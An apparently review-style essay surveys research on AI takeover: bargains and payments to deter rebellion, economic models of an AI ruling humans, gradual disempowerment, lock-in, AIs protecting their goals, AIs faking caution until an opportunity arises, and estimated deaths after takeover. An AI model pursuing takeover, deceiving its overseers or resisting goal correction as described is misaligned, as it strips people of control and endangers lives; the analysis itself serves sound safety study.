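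A very risk-averse AI might also want control as insurance against disaster. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers one that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up an almost certain fortune in blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Suppose there is a 20% risk of such a disaster, and a successful takeover would prevent it. A takeover attempt with even odds of success would cut the risk to 10%. Cooperating would leave the risk at 20%, but the AI would have a 51% chance of being paid and could use its pay to offset some of the damage. The chance of a disaster with no relief would then be only 9.8%. An AI this risk-averse cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, so it would still cooperate. This result depends on the pay surviving the disaster. Otherwise, the AI would face a 20% risk if it cooperated and a 10% risk if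 it rebelled.

Developers would also have to train this attitude successfully. They can calculate the right choice between two small gambles and reward it accurately, which is much easier than judging whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. In an experiment the paper cites, Betley and colleagues needed only 32 examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Zhang and colleagues found that caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

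None of those models had a real chance to take over the world, and developers can't safely test a model by giving it one. An AI that already had an ambitious goal when this training began could fake caution until a real opportunity came. The training therefore has to work before the AI has both a distant goal and enough understanding of its situation to fake caution.

### A ruler that lives off its subjects

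Payments can deter a takeover only while people can withhold them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what would happen as people lost their means of resistance one by one. The AI in Thompson's model wants only paperclips. It needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc, so it has to buy or steal it.

At first, governments can still punish the AI. It prefers stealing to trading only if it can avoid punishment, so it trades when it expects to be punished. People will punish a theft only if doing so would harm them less than tolerating it. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime. Such tolerance is more dangerous with an AI that is gathering power, because it could acquire a great deal through thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing.

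Thompson then makes the AI too strong for any government but gives it equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, and they leave for good if the AI takes everything. If it takes only part of their output, they stay. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s the smaller amount it gets each year after that, and T the amount it can skim every year without driving people away, where S > T > s. With a yearly discount factor δ, skimming is at least as good when

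T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or two thirds, which corresponds to a discount rate of 50% a year, since 1/1.5 = 2/3. An AI with a lower discount rate will skim. People are safer in this case only if some rival would treat them better. They have nowhere to go if the rivals collude or one of them outgrows the rest.

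For an AI with no rivals, Thompson uses an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output. It can collect more in the long run by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much the following year. The condition is the same as before, with T now the yearly tax. The AI never pays for what it takes, and Thompson accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery. A patient AI would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output by enough.

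In the earlier takeover model, a long goal horizon made an AI more willing to seize control, but once the AI rules, it protects people by giving the AI a reason to keep them productive. Thompson therefore warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire. Thompson also expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan, but this is poorly supported, since an AI that could exist for centuries might not care what happens that far ahead. Even a patient AI has reason to loot if it expects a rival to displace it next year.

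The protection also depends on people being the ruler's best source of output. Suppose it could spend 1,000 once to replace its subjects with machines that bring in 60 a year, compared with the 40 it collects in tax. The extra 20 a year is worth 20/r at a discount rate of r, which is more than 1,000 when r is below 2%. With these invented numbers, the ruler's policy depends on its patience as follows:

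| Ruler's discount rate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Above 50% a year | Takes everything at once |
| Between about 2% and 50% | Taxes people and keeps them productive |
| Below about 2% | Replaces people with machines |

The most patient ruler now has the least use for people, and the middle range shrinks as machines become cheaper. The fate of people it no longer needs would depend on other things, such as whether it cares even slightly about their survival.

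In Thompson's last case, the AI deals with people only once, so it gains nothing from keeping them productive. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. It pays if β ≥ I/E, where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

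Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but people who trade in it receive a proper price, while a taxed population receives nothing. The result looks good because it assumes the AI can take goods but can't force anyone to make them, which is hard to believe of an AI strong enough to run the slave economy Thompson describes.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems roughly as capable as people. Such systems have some chance of escaping human control, but they could also lose a conflict with humans. Under current law they are property, so a company can delete or retrain one whose goals it dislikes, and the state will support the company if the AI resists. Threatening such an AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

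Salib and Goldstein treat the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, no matter what the other side does, each side does better by attacking, even though both would prefer peace to attacking each other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes retraining the AI or switching it off. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People keep the peace |
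|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps the peace | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if it doesn't. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 if it doesn't. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and people face the same choice, so both sides attack.

A legal right not to be deleted would give an AI reason not to fight only under some payoffs. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better, which Salib and Goldstein represent by moving to the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would get from a one-sided attack. The AI would then obey, since fighting brings it only 1,000. But the transfer has to exceed 1,000 and still leave people with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead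 of 5,000, no transfer could do both. Every concession also leaves people with less, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power to use as it liked. Even an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma if nobody enforces it, because a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. Courts remove that incentive, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. Peace therefore has to rest on the value of all the small trades that a war would end.

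The less patient the two sides are, the more they must earn from trade each year for it to deter a surprise attack. In the table, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 more than it would by keeping the peace. Suppose each side also earned 100 a year from trade for as long as both kept the peace. At a discount rate of 4%, the trade is worth 2,500, which is enough to deter an attack. At 10%, it is worth 1,000, which is not enough.

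Even at 4%, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Peace is worth 5,500 to each side if both keep it, but neither will keep it unless it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the trade were worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 11% would be enough. Trade can therefore make peace possible and reduce the trust it requires, but either side could still attack because it fears the other will.

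Salib and Goldstein compare the long-run gains from trade with a share of the limited wealth that exists today. This understates what a winner gets, because an AI that can produce goods without people would take today's wealth and keep its own future output. By going to war, it would lose only the part of its future output that depends on people.

### Broken promises

People control most of the information an AI receives, so it can't easily check whether an offer is real. Developers who make false offers in tests also give it reason to distrust real ones. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests setting up channels in which nobody may make a false offer, publishing commitments where AIs will find them, and creating a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. Most importantly, people should pay what they promise. A long record of paying 10 cents a day is cheap to build, but it is better evidence that a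 company would make small payments than that it would pay millions.

A legislature that grants an AI legal rights could also repeal them. The right to trade would probably be harder to repeal than a right not to be deleted, because the firms and customers who benefit from the trade would have a reason to defend it.

The AI may break its promises too. The payment model treats cooperation and rebellion as alternatives, but an AI that can prepare in secret can collect wages until it rebels. The prospect of losing pay deters it only if it expects more. If wages stop when the company retires the AI, they will no longer deter it as retirement approaches, when it has least to lose. An AI with contract rights could likewise honour every agreement until it was strong enough to ignore the courts.

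Thompson suggests that a ruling AI might cap its own taxes, because people who trusted the cap would produce more. If nobody can punish the AI, its only reason to keep the cap is that it benefits from what people will produce in the future.

### Fast shifts in power

A bargain between equals may not last if one side is growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which the stronger side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. They argue that trade avoids the problem because it makes both sides richer.

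The argument is weaker if power shifts quickly. Suppose people in the example above expect the AI to be able to overrule them within ten years. At 100 a year, they can then count on at most 1,000 from trade, while attacking first would gain them 2,000. The AI can make the same calculation and may strike before they do. Peace would need much more valuable trade, a slower shift, or some protection for people that lasts after the AI becomes stronger.

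Payments have a different weakness, in that the amount needed can stay small until just before no amount works. Take an AI with α = 0.01 that is 90% sure of being paid. When a takeover has a 10% chance of success, $12 is enough to prevent it. The required payment rises to $81 at a 50% chance and only $450 at 89%, but at 90% no payment works. A company could pay a trivial wage for years without trouble, and then one improvement in the AI's abilities could make the wage ineffective.

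*Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain of success. It proposes making deals with weaker systems first, paying them to reveal their real goals and to help align their successors. People may not be able to judge the alignment research for years, so they might have to delay payment. If the AI discounted future payments at 10% a year, it would have to receive about $633 in five years to match a payment of $394 today. The AI must also believe that people will still be able to pay by then. These deals would help only if they produced results before the stronger systems arrived.

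### If people have nothing worth buying

Thompson answers this worry with comparative advantage, as do Salib and Goldstein. This is the principle that a party can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to design 100 machine parts or to produce 10 kilograms of zinc. In the time it takes to produce one kilogram, it could design 10 parts. If a miner will sell a kilogram for the value of one design, the AI should buy the zinc and spend its time on designs.

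This shows that trading with the miner is better for the AI than leaving the miner alone, but not that it is better than taking the land, energy and food the miner lives on. If those resources could run a machine that produced five times as much zinc, the AI would gain more by taking them. Even if the AI took nothing, the price it was willing to pay might be too low for the miner to live on.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But an AI that needed nothing from people would have no use for the payment.

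Payments to a risk-averse AI depend less than trade does on what people can produce. People with no useful skills left could still pay it in money or computing time, provided they still owned some. They could also live on rent from land, mines and power stations. But property is worth something to its owners only while courts or armies can defend it. An AI strong enough to defy both would probably think a takeover was more likely to succeed than people were to pay it.

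## How could an AI's control accumulate, and how long could it last?

Bargains with an AI protect people only while people have something the AI can't simply take. They could lose that position in two ways. In a planned takeover, one or more AIs work towards control and seize it. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and the public rely on AI systems for more and more tasks until people have little influence left, even if no system planned to take it.

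### Planned takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales outlines conditions in which AI systems might seize power. In his scenario, AI tools speed up AI research, and profits from AI fund more of it. AI systems come to outnumber people and outperform them in many fields, and people put these systems in charge of much of the economy and the armed forces. If enough of the systems then seek more power and can coordinate, they may be able to take it.

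Coordination is the hardest of these conditions to judge. Systems with different goals may not trust one another, and people could offer some of them a better deal for exposing the plan. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were such copies, though they also shared a test and a grader. The systems must also decide when to act, which depends on how patient they are and how soon they expect developers to replace them.

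### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such plan. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed: economies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need does much to keep institutions in line with human interests, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI that did people's jobs better and more cheaply would remove that need.

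The economic step starts with wages. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and companies make what people will spend it on. If AI systems do the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever receives it. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI. A company whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and copying an AI system is far faster than training an expert. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so an early rise in wages would not show that people's position was safe.

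People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start with all the income in an economy, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they are 81% richer but receive only about 10% of all income, so most production serves other ends. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because they must compete with AI systems for land and energy. If the price of land and energy rises as fast as the economy, people who could once afford ten times what they needed can barely afford enough after the same 30 years.

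A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. AI could also replace the police officers, soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders, and could help governments predict and suppress protest. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is.

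The cultural step is a change in which ideas spread. Until now, beliefs and customs have depended on people to pass them on, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and select much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because AI systems pass them on easily, even if they harm people. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that humans are losing control of culture, since the harm was small and companies changed their products to suppress the character.

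Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that increase their profits. A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government restricts harmful AI-made media, it gains power over what citizens hear. Owning the AI companies might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

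*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents' behaviour, with no single defining event. There may therefore be no obvious moment when people realise they have to act. But much of the process would happen in public, over years in which people still had votes, courts and armies they could use to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which held back would fall behind those that didn't, so restraint would require international agreement. This is plausible, but the outcome then depends on how strong the competition is and how badly governments coordinate, and Kulveit and colleagues quantify neither.

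*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. A financial crisis or a public backlash could interrupt that progress. The comparison with rentier states also supports only part of the argument. It suggests what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but oil-rich governments still need people to staff their police and armies, and nobody has observed a government that can do without people entirely.

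Gradual disempowerment could also make a planned takeover easier. If people have already handed control of banks, factories and weapons to AI systems, a power-seeking AI has less left to seize and faces fewer people who can stop it.

### Does AI power mean human powerlessness?

Growing AI power doesn't by itself make people powerless. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes wealthy and can do more, and the patients can do more too. Power over others, however, requires someone to be subject to it. The thesis that power helps with most goals is about the power to do things, so it doesn't directly imply that people will lose out.

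People could become powerless in three ways, which Bales names as follows:

- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people
- incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves
- disenfranchisement, in which people lose their influence over the course of civilisation

An AI might dominate people to use their work or to stop them from switching it off. Both reasons apply only within a range of abilities that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI can't control people, and a much stronger one gains little from their work and has little to fear from them. If AI improves steadily, it will pass through this zone, but it might leave people alone after that. Even within the zone, an AI may do better by trading with people than by using force.

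Competition for resources could outlast the Goldilocks zone, because an AI could want land and energy even if it neither needed nor feared people. How much it took would depend on its goals. A system that must advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, may want all of them. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

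An AI that left people to govern themselves on Earth but took everything beyond it would largely disenfranchise them without incapacitating them. It might spare Earth because it cared about people a little, or because they could retaliate with weapons.

Bales is right that power is not a fixed sum, but some kinds of influence nearly are. One group's share of the votes can grow only if another's shrinks, even when both groups are getting richer. Gradual disempowerment could therefore go together with rising living standards, as people became better able to live well but had a smaller share in joint decisions.

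### Why an AI's rule might last

Human regimes seldom last more than a few centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make much longer-lasting ones possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think institutions built on AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this is feasible but leave open how likely it is.

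Lock-in occurs when an important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled. *What is lock-in?* reports a narrower definition from Riedel, in which values are locked in if a singleton holds them and they don't change. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky admitted that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy", though he had linked to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the argument in much more detail.

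Finnveden and colleagues discuss institutions that people set up using AI systems they can trust. They don't discuss whether a misaligned AI could set up similar institutions after a takeover. It could use most of their methods, but it would face its own version of the alignment problem, since it would have to make sure that the systems working for it shared its goals. It could make this easier by copying itself instead of designing new systems.

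Exact copying of minds would solve the problem of succession. A founder's writings preserve only a little of what the founder thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and restart it in its original state to decide each hard case.

Stored data decays, but an institution can keep several copies, compare them, and restore any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, and that the institution compares and repairs them once a year. The goal is lost if most of the copies fail in the same year:

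| Number of copies | Average time until most copies fail together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years |

Keeping the copies in different places makes it less likely that one earthquake or fire destroys several at once. More efficient codes can provide the same protection with less storage.

Loyal AI enforcers would also remove the risk that soldiers and officials change sides. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would have no reason to defect, and they could watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, assigning one AI to each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's total output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to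 $7 trillion. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. They also think much less surveillance would be enough, because a dominant regime would mainly have to stop others from building powerful weapons or leaving for space.

The table compares the usual causes of a regime's fall with the mechanisms that might remove them.

| Cause of fall | What might remove it | What could still go wrong |
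|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | No rival of similar strength | A rival may survive or appear later |
| Leaders die and their successors differ | Exact copies of an AI that doesn't age | The AI's goals may change as it learns |
| New technologies favour new values | An overwhelming lead, or a ban on new technology | A ban may leave the regime unprepared |
| Soldiers and officials defect | Loyal AI systems | All of them may fail in the same way |
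| The population revolts | Surveillance and superior force | Hackers may disable centralised systems |
| Disaster destroys records or bases | Error correction and storage in many places | The disaster may be worldwide |

Removing only one of these causes might achieve little. Although the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Hitler's regime, for example, fell after 12 years because it lost the war, and it would have lost even if he hadn't aged.

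An AI's regime could last even if it weren't secure at first. If it faced a 20% risk of losing control in every century, it would have only an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if it halved that risk with each new century, to 10%, then 5% and so on, it would have about a 65% chance of never losing control. Whether an AI's rule lasts therefore depends heavily on what it does in its first few centuries.

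### Spreading to other galaxies

Control that began on Earth could spread to other galaxies. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to capture the Sun's energy could launch self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's output. If they are right, whoever controlled the solar system at launch could choose the goals that the probes carried across a large part of the universe. Anyone who gained control later would struggle to overtake the probes.

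Settlements around many stars would also protect a regime against local disasters, including the eventual death of the Sun. But distance would make them hard to supervise. A settlement in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would wait about 5 million years for a reply from Earth, because light takes about 2.5 million years each way. Each settlement would therefore have to keep its own goals stable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could all carry the same rules for resolving any differences if they met again.

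If several independent groups sent probes in different directions, they might remain permanently divided, with no later authority able to unite them, even if none of the groups controlled the others. The expansion of space will eventually separate them anyway. In about 150 billion years, a traveller will be able to reach at most a few dozen of the nearest galaxies, and an institution that dominates such a cluster by then would never face interference from outside it.

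### What could bring it down

Natural disasters are probably not the main threat. Toby Ord puts the risk that a natural catastrophe destroys humanity, or causes a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A regime facing only that risk would last a million years on average. AI systems should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by blocking sunlight and killing plants, while computers could run on nuclear power. An alien civilisation might be strong enough to overthrow the regime, but Finnveden and colleagues think any meeting is probably billions of years away.

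Rival AI systems are a more immediate problem. The case for extreme durability assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. A successful planned takeover might create one, but gradual disempowerment would more likely leave many companies, governments and AI systems competing with one another. In such a world no regime could freeze technology to protect its values, because its competitors would overtake it. But people wouldn't necessarily regain their influence when a regime fell, because AI regimes could replace one another for centuries.

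Exact copies of an AI may also fight each other. The copies share a goal if the AI wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, but if it wants to own as many as possible, each copy wants them for itself. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for copies of human brains, each of which would pursue its own happiness, and they expect newly designed systems to be easier to control. A selfish AI could likewise build servants that cared about its interests instead of their own, but it would have to design them rather than copy itself.

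An AI's goals may change as it learns, because a goal such as preserving democracy depends on concepts that the AI may come to understand differently. To limit this, an institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have less-informed copies check better-informed ones, and put hard questions to many copies, giving each the arguments in a different order. These precautions work well against random drift, but less well if every copy finds the same new argument convincing. In the storage example, if a single cause had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of corrupting every copy at once, the goal would last less than 10,000 years on average, even with a million copies.

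Finnveden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider arguments that might change its values. It could halt philosophy and, in the extreme case, all technological progress. But if it halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. They are therefore less confident that goals would stay stable than that stored information would survive or that a dominant institution could defend itself. They also allow that institutions that reflect freely might all end up with similar values. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in very different ones.

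### Would an AI protect its own goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom expect an AI to resist changes to its final goals because, for example, an AI that stops wanting paperclips will stop making them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not being instrumentally irrational. They reason that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has given up a goal is no longer required to pursue it.

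In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, which is not irrational either, because she no longer wants it blue.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that moment and pressing the button is necessary for that. Southan answers that she can look ahead using her present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if she won't have the goal when it happens.

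To see what this disagreement means for an AI, suppose it will work for another 100 days. It can keep its goal of making paperclips and make 10 a day, change its goal to making cakes and make 10 a day, or change its goal to making crumbs and make 1,000 a day.

| How the AI judges the future | Keep paperclips | Change to cakes | Change to crumbs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Keeps its goal |
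| By the goal it will have each day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | Changes to crumbs |
| By whether it fails at a goal while it has it | No failure | No failure | No failure | Any of the three |

An AI that judges the future by its present goal will protect that goal, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An AI that judges by its future goals will give itself the easiest goal it can find. Southan, Ward and Semler have shown at most that an AI could be rational without judging the future by its present goal. An AI that cares only about this afternoon has no reason to protect what it will want tomorrow.

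This weakens the claim that every intelligent agent will protect its goals, but it is less informative about the AI systems people are likely to build. Another critic in the online discussion expects developers to build systems that judge the future by their present goals. People roughly do this, current models seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it is a claim about particular kinds of AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a completely alien mind.

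Even an AI that let its goals drift might eventually settle on one. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of adopting a goal that it then protected from change, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and would be almost certain to within 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that societies will probably stabilise some of their features eventually. The goal the AI settled on would depend partly on luck. While the AI remained in control, people would regain influence only if that goal, or an earlier one, gave the AI a reason to return it.

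## Would an AI that took control kill people?

If an AI took control, the people it took control from might die soon afterward, however long its control lasted. Bostrom's two reasons an AI might kill people are that they might be a threat and that their bodies contain useful matter, but we can't infer from these how many would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die in expectation, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction.

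The 50% is an average over outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying, not a forecast that half of humanity would survive. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his estimates are one researcher's guesses, most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Three causes of death

Greenblatt gives three reasons an AI takeover could kill people: the AI might kill to win or keep power, its industrial expansion might make the Earth uninhabitable, or it might actively want to kill people.

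AI systems that wanted more energy and materials might kill people without any ill will, by building so much that they wrecked the climate or took the planet apart. Training could also give an AI a wish to kill people, because people appear in most of what it learns from and it might develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the state of the people who happen to be alive.

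| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to win or keep power (if expansion does not cause extinction) | 5% | 25% of people in expectation |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people in expectation |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All three | about 25% | about 50% of people in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to slightly less than 25%, which he rounds up to 25%. The deaths from each cause can't simply be added because the causes overlap. He estimates that about 35% of people would die in the 75% of cases without extinction, so the expected death toll is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51% of people.

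Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include an AI rewiring people's brains to make them approve of it, or copying their minds onto computers when they would object even after thinking it over. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. Nate Soares explains why in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The energy in the Earth's living things is trivial next to the Sun's, but an AI could use both. It would gain from burning the forests as long as it got more energy from them than it used to collect it. And if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

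People's survival depends on how much the AI would lose by keeping them alive and whether anything would make it accept that loss. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. For a patient AI, the main loss is the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach during the delay. He estimates this loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could ultimately use.

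Keeping the Earth itself habitable would delay the AI more, because it would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt expects the delay would probably be less than a year, and the AI would still lose only about a billionth of the resources it could otherwise obtain. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take a trillionth of those resources.

Even very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. In a reply to Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident an AI would care about people less than this.

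Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that an AI's industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that slight motivation would fail to save them, which leaves a 68% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. He also gives a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. This possibility lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. He then reduces the remaining 28% to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

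### When a month is too long

The loss is this small only for a patient AI. An AI that discounts the future at 10% a year values the whole expansion about 0.8% less if it starts a month later, since 1 − e^(−0.1/12) = 0.0083. That is over eight million times the billionth that a patient AI would lose. Even at a discount rate of 0.001% a year, the loss is about one part in 1.2 million. An AI willing to give up no more than a billionth of its prospects to spare people would do so only if it hardly discounted the future.

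Greenblatt recognises this exception, but adds that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about what it could gain and be more willing to accept a deal. That is true of a very impatient AI. But in the earlier model of a ten-year takeover with even odds of success, an AI went ahead at any discount rate below 62% a year. At a wide range of rates, an AI would be patient enough to take over but too impatient to wait a month for people it cared about only slightly.

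Impatience can also give an AI more reason to spare people if the rewards of expansion are far away. Suppose an AI discounts at 10% a year, and most of what it wants from expansion will arrive in a century. That reward is now worth e^(−10), or 0.0045%, of its full value to the AI. A month's delay reduces this by only 0.8%, which is about 0.4 millionths of the full reward. If the AI values the lives of people alive today at a millionth of the full reward, it will accept the delay to spare them.

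Competition can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose two AI systems of equal size each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be half the size of its rival and have a third of the total instead of half. The world as a whole loses almost nothing from the delay, but the AI that pauses loses a third of its share. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

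An AI might also want to keep people alive but fail to act on it. People and organisations seldom pursue very small aims well when those aims are unrelated to their main work, even if doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, though he also lists a limited capacity to pursue small aims among the ways it could fail. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to keep people alive and never act on that.

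### Would an AI care about people as they are?

Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but that doesn't protect them if the AI has no wish to spare them. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares asking an AI to leave us the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to give it to you.

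This defeats the argument that AI systems will leave us alone because the solar system is large, but it doesn't affect Greenblatt's argument, which assumes that the AI cares about people a little. The dispute is over what form that care would take.

In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one critic objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you like peaches much more than apples, you buy peaches every time rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy to preserve the Earth. The galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it likes better. The AI might kill everyone to get the galaxy, even if it would prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them.

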